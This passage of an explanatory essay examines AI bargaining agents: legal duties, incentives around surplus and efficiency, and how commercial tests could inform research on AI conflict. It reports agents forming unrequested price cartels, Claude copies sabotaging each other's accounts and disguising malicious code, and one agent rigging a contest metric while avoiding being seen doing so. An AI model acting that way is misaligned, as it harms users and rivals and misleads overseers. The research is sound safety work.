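Companies can try to settle the matter by contract. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) describes the terms of Robinhood, an online brokerage, under which users bear all the risk of trades that AI agents make for them. Even with such terms, if an autonomous system that trades for a retail customer is giving investment advice under US law, regulators still have to decide whether the adviser is the developer, the platform or the firm that licensed the tool. Investment advisers owe their clients a duty of loyalty and care, so any company that might be found to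 be the adviser has a reason to test the agent and keep the results.

#### Consumer protection

A retailer whose agent haggles with shoppers must also follow consumer law. US law prohibits unfair and deceptive business practices, whether a person or a program carries them out. Since April 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies for breaking consumer law without first going to court, and the fines can reach 10 percent of worldwide turnover. A sales agent could cost a retailer a lot of money by falsely telling thousands of shoppers that someone else is about to buy the last item.

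Consumer law mostly protects consumers from businesses. If a shopper's agent lies to a retailer, the retailer can sue for fraud but usually can't rely on consumer law. Consumer law also usually doesn't cover a sale between two private people, like that of Robb's keyboard, because neither is a business. But Meta is a business, so consumer law does apply to what it tells Robb about Muse.

Advertising law gives companies the most direct reason to measure how well their agents bargain. In the US, an advertiser needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, so a company that wants to advertise that its agent saves shoppers 10 percent needs evidence that it does. Getting that evidence requires comparing prices, which is close to measuring surplus share. The company wouldn't have to check how many worthwhile deals the agent lost or what it told the sellers.

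#### Price agreements

The Sherman Act makes it a crime for competitors to agree on prices, but charging the same price as a rival is generally legal if there is no agreement. In 2015 US prosecutors charged an online poster seller over a price agreement that the seller and competitors had made themselves, using software only to carry it out.

In Vending-Bench Arena, some agents formed a price agreement that nobody had asked for. In such a case, a court might find that the sellers had agreed through their agents, or that no person had agreed to anything. A firm would be unwise to rely on the second finding, especially if its agent's messages contain an explicit price floor. A test with one buyer and one seller can't reveal a cartel, so the firm has a reason to run its sales agent alongside competing sellers and read what they write to one another.

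### Who wants which measure

The law sets a minimum standard, and companies choose what else to measure based on how they make money. Suppose a tougher agent would raise the price of the keyboard from $55 to $65 but lose some sales. The table shows how many sales each party could lose before the tougher agent left it worse off. It assumes that the marketplace charges a fee of 10 percent of the price, and it ignores that fee when calculating the buyer's and seller's gains.

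| Party | Gain per sale at $55 | Gain per sale at $65 | Sales it could afford to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | $15 | $25 | 40% |
| Marketplace | $5.50 | $6.50 | 15% |
| Buyer | $15 | $5 | none |
| Buyer and seller together | $30 | $30 | none |

A seller choosing an agent should therefore care mostly about its share of the surplus and tolerate quite a few failed negotiations. A marketplace should care more about the deal rate, although its fee gives it a mild preference for high prices.

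The last row applies to a developer whose model represents both the buyer and the seller. A higher price moves $10 from one customer to the other, while a failed sale costs them $30 in total. Such a developer seems to have good reason to measure efficiency but little reason to measure surplus share.

Few developers will have every buyer and every seller as customers. In the earlier example, a seller names one price, p, for an item worth nothing to the seller, and the buyer values it anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose a fraction m of buyers use the same developer's model as the seller, and the developer cares equally about all its customers. It would want to maximize p(1 − p) + m(1 − p)²/2, the seller's profit plus the part of the buyers' gain that goes to its own customers. The best price is (1 − m)/(2 − m). If no buyers are customers, this is 1/2, the same as for a seller scored on profit.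 If half are, the price falls to 1/3, and two thirds of the sales close instead of half. If a fifth are, the price falls only to 0.44, so a developer has to be very large before this incentive lowers the price much.

A developer with customers on both sides might want to let the two agents compare reservation prices and split the difference. Each user would have to agree to this, since someone who acts for both sides of a deal normally needs the consent of both. Even then, users would have a reason to give their agents false limits. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem also applies to deals made through an intermediary, so a shared model can't prevent every breakdown unless users are honest with it.

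#### Rival developers

Competition weakens the case for restraint because sellers have a reason to switch to a rival developer's agent if they know it would earn them more. At a price of 1/3, the seller expects a profit of 0.222, which is 11 percent less than the 0.250 that a rival's profit-maximizing agent would earn.

Switching to the tough agent can hurt the same people later. Someone who sells once and buys once would gain a total of 0.444 if every seller used the restrained agent, which charges 1/3, and 0.375 if every seller used the tough one, which charges 1/2. But that person gains the most, 0.472, by selling with the tough agent while everyone else uses the restrained one. This is again a prisoner's dilemma, and a single developer can't get its customers out of it while rivals offer them a tougher agent.

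The pressure is weaker where customers can't tell the agents apart, as seemed to be the case in Project Deal. A developer might then be able to offer an agent that gives up a little profit without losing customers.

#### Selling the stronger model

The argument that a developer gains little from shifting the surplus also assumes that every customer pays for the same model. Anthropic and other developers sell several models at different prices. In Project Deal, the stronger model moved the price by around $2.50 in favor of whichever side had it. Suppose the stronger model costs $1 more per deal. A seller who upgrades comes out $1.50 ahead, and the buyer loses $2.50. If the buyer then upgrades too, the price moves back to about where it started. Each side has paid an extra $1 without getting a better price, and the developer has collected an extra $2.

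A developer whose models bargain for both sides can therefore profit from the contest over surplus share, even though its customers as a group can't. Upgrading to a stronger model can be worthwhile for customers when it finds trades that a weaker one would miss. But the developer can sell the upgrade even when it finds no new trades, as long as customers fear being represented by the weaker agent. Ranking models by surplus share would help sell upgrades, while ranking them by efficiency might not, because leading models now close nearly every deal in some tests.

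The companies best placed to measure efficiency in real trade may therefore have mixed feelings about doing so. A marketplace can see both sides' offers and messages, but it doesn't know anyone's reservation price, so when a negotiation fails it can't tell whether a deal was possible. A developer whose model represents both sides could tell, because each user has told an agent what they would accept. But the developer would need both users' permission to compare the two figures, even after the negotiation.

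## Whether commercial tests measure what leads to conflict

A developer whose model represented both sides of a sale could tell that a missed deal had been possible, but not why the two sides missed it, which is what conflict researchers mainly want to know. A better model may solve the problem if deals are lost to arithmetic errors, but greater ability could make matters worse if the model won't move from an extreme demand or would accept a loss to leave a rival worse off.

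### Why rational parties fail to settle

In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why leaders might fail to find a bargain that leaves them better off than war would. He concluded that rational leaders can fail for essentially two reasons. They may have private information that they have reason to misstate, or they may be unable to make promises that the other side can trust.

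A government knows better than its enemy how strong its army is and how much it would endure. Telling the enemy won't settle a dispute, because a weak government would also claim to be strong. The enemy has to guess, and may decide that a larger demand is worth some risk of war.

Two countries can go to war even when neither hides anything, because one can't trust the other's promises. Suppose a territory yields 100 a year for ten years. The winner of a war would own it for all the remaining years, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. The stronger country has a 60 percent chance of winning now, but its army is growing, and next year its chance will be 80 percent. If the weaker country fights now, it can expect 40 percent of 1,000, less 10, or 390. If it waits, it can get at most 290, which is all 100 this year plus 190 of the remaining 900, because the stronger country could by then get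 710 by fighting. The weaker country therefore attacks, although both would do better with a settlement that gave the weaker country 400 over the ten years. The stronger country could promise that settlement, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once its army had grown.

When the stakes can't be divided, as with a holy site, the problem is again that nobody can enforce a promise, so this isn't a separate third cause. The two sides could toss a coin for the site, but the loser could still go to war.

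Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* adds incompatible commitments to Fearon's causes. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broadly human abilities or better. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives an example in which two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of some resource. If verifying the other's commitment takes time, both may commit before either finds out, and no division can then satisfy them. Making the commitment conditional doesn't necessarily help, because an agent that promises to back down if the other has also committed gives the other a reason to demand more.

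### Traits that make a fight more likely

The parties Fearon describes would rather not fight, but some agents might mind fighting less, or even want to fight. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* lists traits that the Center on Long-Term Risk would like to measure in AI systems. They include spite (a preference for frustrating others), vengefulness (spite toward those who seem to have done wrong), a taste for risk, and tendencies to make large threats, escalate disputes and punish too harshly. Clifton also describes unforgiving agents, which would rather punish the other side indefinitely than accept anything but their preferred settlement.

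Spite makes peace harder by shrinking the range of acceptable deals. In the one-off territorial dispute, where war was worth 50 to the stronger country and 30 to the weaker, peace was possible if the stronger got between 50 and 70. If the stronger country counts each point its rival gets as a point lost, war would put it 20 points ahead. To do as well from a peaceful division, it would need at least 60, so the range shrinks from 20 points to 10. If the weaker country is equally spiteful, it won't concede more than 60 either. The only division left is 60 to 40, and neither side has any reason to prefer that to war.

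Scoring an agent on relative gain rewards this preference. Evolutionary theorists have shown how competition for rank can favor spite in living things, and Clifton expects similar pressure if developers select the AI agents that do best relative to their opponents.

The Center on Long-Term Risk describes other ways a model could become spiteful. A reputation for spite can make others give in, so training may reinforce spite as a bargaining tactic. A model may also learn it by imitating people who retaliate even when it doesn't benefit them. A tendency to punish harshly can also survive training because it is never acted on. If every agent would punish a betrayal forever, none betrays, and the harm the punishment would do never shows up in training.

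These traits are hard to test for because some willingness to punish is useful. A supplier that never responds to a broken contract encourages further breaches. Taylor therefore wants measures that distinguish excessive punishment from deterrence, and asks whether training a model to resist exploitation also makes it more punitive.

### Would capable agents avoid costly fights anyway?

If war wastes resources, two very capable AI systems might agree on who would win and divide what is in dispute accordingly. Allan Dafoe, who led the 2020 paper on cooperative AI, calls a strong version of this idea the "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis". Unlike governments, AI systems might be able to let a counterparty inspect copies of themselves to show that they aren't bluffing, or jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty.

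*When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, a 2022 Center on Long-Term Risk series by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, examines whether transparency between AI systems would be enough to prevent conflict. It argues that early systems may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can build transparent successors. A system that could build one might still choose not to, for fear of falling behind a rival in the meantime. Some systems may also be too complex for anyone to verify how willing they are to fight. Even if agents became very good at inspecting each other, they could still make incompatible commitments, because an agent sometimes has to commit before it knows what others have done.

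The reply shows that capable agents could fight, but not that they are likely to. According to the series itself, the real disagreements are about how likely and how large such conflicts would be.

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni also ask whether conflict needs separate research. If AI systems reliably did what their overseers wanted, and the overseers didn't want a war, ordinary alignment work might be enough. They see several ways it might fall short. Developers might settle early on designs that can't make trustworthy promises, AI systems might gradually distort what their overseers want, or a disaster might leave no overseer to consult. They also think modest changes to training might make a system less spiteful even if it ended up with goals nobody intended.

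### How a sale differs from a fight

| Feature | Typical sale | Dangerous conflict | Commercial tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | Reservation prices | Strength and willingness to fight | Common |
| Cost of no deal | Both keep what they had | Both lose things they had | Missed gains, or at worst a bankrupt vending business |
| Other partners | Often many | Often none | Many in Project Deal and Magentic Marketplace; none in two-party tests |
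| Enforcement | Courts, refunds and reviews | Often none | Automatic in most tests; Vending-Bench agents can break promises |
| Threats of harm | Mostly refusing to trade | Attack or sabotage | Rare; control of a rival's supplies in Vending-Bench Arena comes closest |
| Repeated dealing | Common between firms | A war may leave one side unable to deal again | Vending-Bench and pricing games; rare elsewhere |
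| Stakes | A few dollars up to a large contract | Survival, or suffering on an enormous scale | Small or simulated |

Commercial tests cover hidden information well, but they mostly leave out promises that can't be trusted. The software that runs a simulated sale usually completes the deal as soon as both sides accept, so a model can't break the deal and has no reason to fear that its counterparty will.

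Vending-Bench Arena is the main exception, because agents there can promise to keep prices up and then undercut one another. But undercutting helps customers, while breaking a peace agreement may start a war, so testers can learn little about conflict from counting broken promises unless they also record what each promise was for.

Real trade between AI agents may resemble conflict more than the table suggests. People rely on courts, reputations and colleagues who remember past dealings to keep one another honest. Anthropic points out that AI agents have "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to". Their owners can still sue each other, but lawsuits may do little to stop an agent that cheats thousands of suppliers out of a few dollars each. If companies want to know how their agents behave when nobody enforces the deal, they have a commercial reason to test the condition that most interests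 conflict researchers.

### What commercial tests can contribute

A company that tests bargaining has to build most of what a conflict test needs. It creates a simulated world where agents have private information, keeps every message, checks the agents' statements against the facts and employs people who can interpret the results. Turning a simulated sale into a simulated crisis may require only changing the payoffs and the description of the situation. Few organizations would pay for this just to study wars between AI systems, which may never happen.

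The number of negotiations in a test matters too, because the most dangerous behavior may be rare. If a model carries out a pointless threat once in every 1,000 negotiations, a test of 100 negotiations has only about a 10 percent chance of revealing it, while a test of 3,000 has a 95 percent chance. Companies and business schools already run tests of that size, and a small academic group could do the same with their software.

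Commercial tests can also show whether a model is honest when the rules make honesty its best strategy. A designer can prove that the rules do this, but has to test a particular model to find out whether it is honest under them. Albayaydh and Zhao ran auctions in which bidders do best to bid exactly what the item is worth to them, whatever the others do. One model did so in all 30 trials, while the other usually came close but bid its exact value only 3.3 percent of the time. The small misstatements did no harm because the item always went to the bidder who valued it most. Similar misstatements could matter more in a peace settlement that relied on both sides reporting their strength accurately.

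The same two models reached agreement in every negotiation when Albayaydh and Zhao had them bargain through a fixed sequence of offers and replies. In open conversation, they already agreed in roughly 93 to 97 percent of cases, so there was little room for improvement. But a fixed procedure is easy to copy, and it might help more in disputes where negotiations fail more often.

A better negotiator can prevent a conflict by finding a deal that a less skilled one would miss. Two countries that can't divide a holy site might still agree that one will own it while the other gets access, money or land elsewhere. Negotiating contracts with several terms tests the ability to find such deals. A model that can find them for a supplier has at least one of the skills it would need to find them in a crisis.

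### How the same skills serve coercion

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues divide the abilities that help agents cooperate into understanding others, communicating with them, making commitments and building institutions. Each can also be used to do harm. An agent that understands what a counterparty values also knows what to threaten. Clear communication conveys the threat, and the ability to commit to carrying it out makes it believable. Institutions can help a group keep its agreements, including agreements to exploit outsiders, as a cartel does.

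The problem is clearest with commitment. In Clifton's earlier model, a target who gives in loses 5 to the threatener. If the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. Making the threat is therefore profitable only if the target gives in more than 29 percent of the time. Suppose targets doubt such threats and would give in only 20 percent of the time. A rational threatener then makes no threat, and no one is harmed. If a new way to make binding commitments persuades 60 percent of targets to give in, threats become profitable, and the other 40 percent of encounters end in a punishment that harms both sides. Perfect commitment might prevent many wars, but, as Clifton warns, a partial improvement could lead to more threats and more harm.

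A profit score rewards a credible final offer whether it speeds up a fair deal or squeezes a desperate supplier. Reinforcement learning on such scores has already produced agents that talk more about firm limits. Such talk is fairly safe in most commercial tests, because if two agents set incompatible limits, the worst result is no sale.

An agent might bring the same habits to a dispute where failing to agree would do far more harm. Suppose two agents have $100 to divide, and each can either commit to demanding $60 or stay flexible. Two flexible agents get $50 each. If only one commits, it gets $60 and the flexible agent gets $40. If both commit, they get nothing. Committing earns more on average than staying flexible as long as fewer than 20 percent of counterparties commit. If the share of agents that commit stabilizes at 20 percent, 4 percent of their meetings end without a deal.

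Now suppose that failure also costs each side $100. Committing pays only if fewer than about 7 percent of counterparties do it, and if agents adjust to this, roughly 0.44 percent of meetings fail. Agents that kept their habits from the market where failure was cheap would still fail in 4 percent of meetings, nine times as often. Those habits were sensible in that market, and a commercial test would have recorded them as such. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether models adjust when the stakes rise.

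### Does behavior in trade predict behavior under threat?

A direct test would put the same models through ordinary sales and disputes with threats, and check whether the models that bargain hardest in the sales also escalate most in the disputes. The main trading experiments, tournaments and business simulations don't make this comparison.

Taylor's agenda describes related experiments by Maxime Riché, a researcher who also worked on the 2023 cooperation tests for language models. Riché trains a model to bargain in a certain way in one setting and then tests it in others. In one version, he teaches a model to act selfishly in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where selfishness means betrayal, and then observes it in settings where a selfish agent might do better to cooperate. In another, he has the model help a spiteful user and checks whether it stays spiteful after the user has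 gone. A company might face a similar problem if it trained its agent on the wishes of ruthless customers and the agent became ruthless with everyone.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team has tested for conflict between AI agents that were not trading with each other. In each trial, three copies of one Claude model had four hours to rewrite the same piece of software. The researchers had told each copy to use a different programming language and had not mentioned the other copies. The copies soon assumed that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work, and disguised malicious code as another agent's.

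Most trials with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking out the rest or never reached a settlement, while 98 percent of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. But the stronger models often locked out the other agents before making peace, and Anthropic warns that more capable models can use force more quickly.

Some of these models also ran businesses in Vending-Bench, which allows a rough comparison. Opus 4.6, which organized a cartel there, handled the software dispute badly, while the more honest Opus 4.8 usually settled it within two hours. Mythos Preview doesn't fit this pattern, because it was deceptive in business but also usually settled within two hours, sometimes after using force. Three models from one company are far too few to establish a link, and newer models may improve on both tests for unrelated reasons.

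Several Mythos 5 trials ended with the agents agreeing to a contest to see which programming language performed best. The agent using Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favor Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The others lost and gave up gracefully. The agents avoided a destructive fight, but one won through subtle manipulation and the others abandoned what their users had asked for. A test that counted only destructive fights would score this as a success, so tests need to score peace, fairness and loyalty to the user separately.

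Power over the counterparty may also change how a model behaves. Compassion in Machine Learning found that models from every developer except Anthropic became highly coercive when they managed a subordinate rather than dealing with a peer. Most bargaining tests pair equals, so they could miss coercion that would appear when a giant retailer's agent negotiates with a supplier that depends on the retailer.

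### Making a commercial test more informative

The simplest improvement is to report how many dollars each side gained, alongside the number of avoidable breakdowns. A tester could then investigate the causes by repeating the failed negotiations with both reservation prices disclosed to both sides. If most of them end in a deal, hidden information was probably the cause. If they still fail, more likely causes are poor arithmetic, rigid demands or a wish to see the other side do badly.

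Testers can look for spite separately. After the last round, they could let the agent pay $1 to make its counterparty lose $50, having told it that the two will never meet again and that nobody else will learn of its choice. Punishing a cheat could be worthwhile if others might hear about it, but here it would deter nobody. If the agent pays anyway, especially when the counterparty did nothing wrong, that is evidence of spite that the negotiated prices could not provide.

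Threats are easy to add to a contract negotiation. Suppose a buyer's agent can shut a supplier out of an ordering system, which would cost the supplier $200 and the buyer $20. The test would record whether the buyer's agent mentions this unprompted, how the supplier's agent responds, and whether the buyer's agent carries out the threat after a refusal, even though doing so would then only lose money. Running the same negotiation without the ordering system would show whether agents' behavior in the ordinary version predicts their behavior when threats are possible. Models may recognize the scenario as a test, as they did more often when Compassion in Machine Learning made one of them a manager. The threat should therefore arise from the business rather than from an obvious prompt.

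A tester could test promises by having the buyer pay after delivery, with no one to enforce payment. The tester could also shift power partway through, for instance by telling both sides that the buyer will have a second supplier next year. The current supplier then has a reason to demand everything now, much like a weaker country facing a rival's growing army. A model that can still reach a deal, perhaps by asking for a deposit, has handled a problem that doesn't come up in most price negotiations.

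Tests can also miss potential conflict if a model bargains only with copies of itself, since the two sides may agree easily just because they bargain toward the same outcome. When Liang and Xu had models bargain with themselves, buyers got 70 percent of the surplus on average with Alibaba's Qwen models and 40 percent with OpenAI's, which left OpenAI sellers with 60 percent. If a Qwen buyer and an OpenAI seller each insisted on these shares, they would together claim 130 percent of the surplus and fail to reach a deal, and tests against copies could not reveal this. The leading models still reached a deal whenever they bargained with each other, so they were flexible about their shares.

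Pairing rivals creates a different problem if the tester then ranks them, because an agent can improve its rank by harming an opponent. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, by the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld, proposes dividing the entrants into two groups. Each agent plays only against the other group and competes for rank only within its own, so it gains nothing by hurting the agents it meets. This produces less data, since with 40 entrants each would face 20 opponents instead of 39. Outsiders could also combine the two rankings, which would bring back the incentive to harm opponents. The split would matter most if only two developers had a realistic chance of coming first, because a game between their agents would otherwise be close to zero-sum.

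### Safe Pareto improvements

Better tests can find agents that are prone to conflict, but some bargains will fail even between careful agents. A safe Pareto improvement makes those failures less harmful. A Pareto improvement is a change that benefits someone and leaves nobody worse off. It is safe if that holds whatever strategies the parties would otherwise have used. The parties don't have to agree on what division is fair.

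One proposal of this kind is the surrogate goal. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld came up with it in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the next year. Suppose a criminal's AI threatens to destroy a company's records unless the company's agent pays. The company could design its agent in advance to treat a harmless act, such as simulating clouds, as if it were as bad as losing the records. The criminal can then threaten to simulate clouds instead and be just as likely to get paid.

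Suppose the agent in Clifton's model gives in 60 percent of the time. Without the surrogate goal, the company loses 5 when its agent pays and 10 when the criminal destroys the records, an average loss of 7. With the surrogate goal, the company still loses 5 when its agent pays but loses nothing when the criminal simulates clouds, so its average loss falls to 3. The criminal still gains 5 from each payment. If running the simulation costs the criminal 1.9, compared with 2 for destroying the records, the criminal's average gain rises from 2.20 to 2.24. Neither side is worse off, and the same would be true if the agent gave in 10 or 90 percent of the time.

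*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) studies how to build surrogate goals into agents that run on language models. It compares them with a commitment never to give in to threats. Unlike that commitment, a surrogate goal doesn't harm the other side or require judging who has the stronger position. But the criminal has no reason to switch to the harmless threat without believing that the agent will treat both threats alike.

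Other versions let agents renegotiate after a failure. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2024) analyzes agents that bargain through programs that can respond to one another. Each program first makes its usual demand. If the demands clash, each program proposes a less destructive outcome, and the agents accept that outcome if the proposals match.

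Even a change that would benefit everyone might not happen. The parties may prefer different improvements and fail to agree on one, or an agent may already have made a commitment that rules them all out. DiGiovanni expects capable AI systems to use safe Pareto improvements by default but isn't certain they will. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer ones, and whether they reason clearly about the alternatives. DiGiovanni expects clear failures to be rare and isn't sure how much they would reveal about future systems.

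A company could run a simple version of such a test with the agents it already uses for contracts. It would offer both sides a cheap fallback, such as binding arbitration, and compare their demands with and without it. A fallback meant to soften the consequences of a failed negotiation can make failure more likely, because an agent with less to lose may ask for more. If each agent demands half of the surplus without the fallback and 60 percent with it, the fallback has caused the negotiation to fail, because the demands now add up to 120 percent of the surplus.
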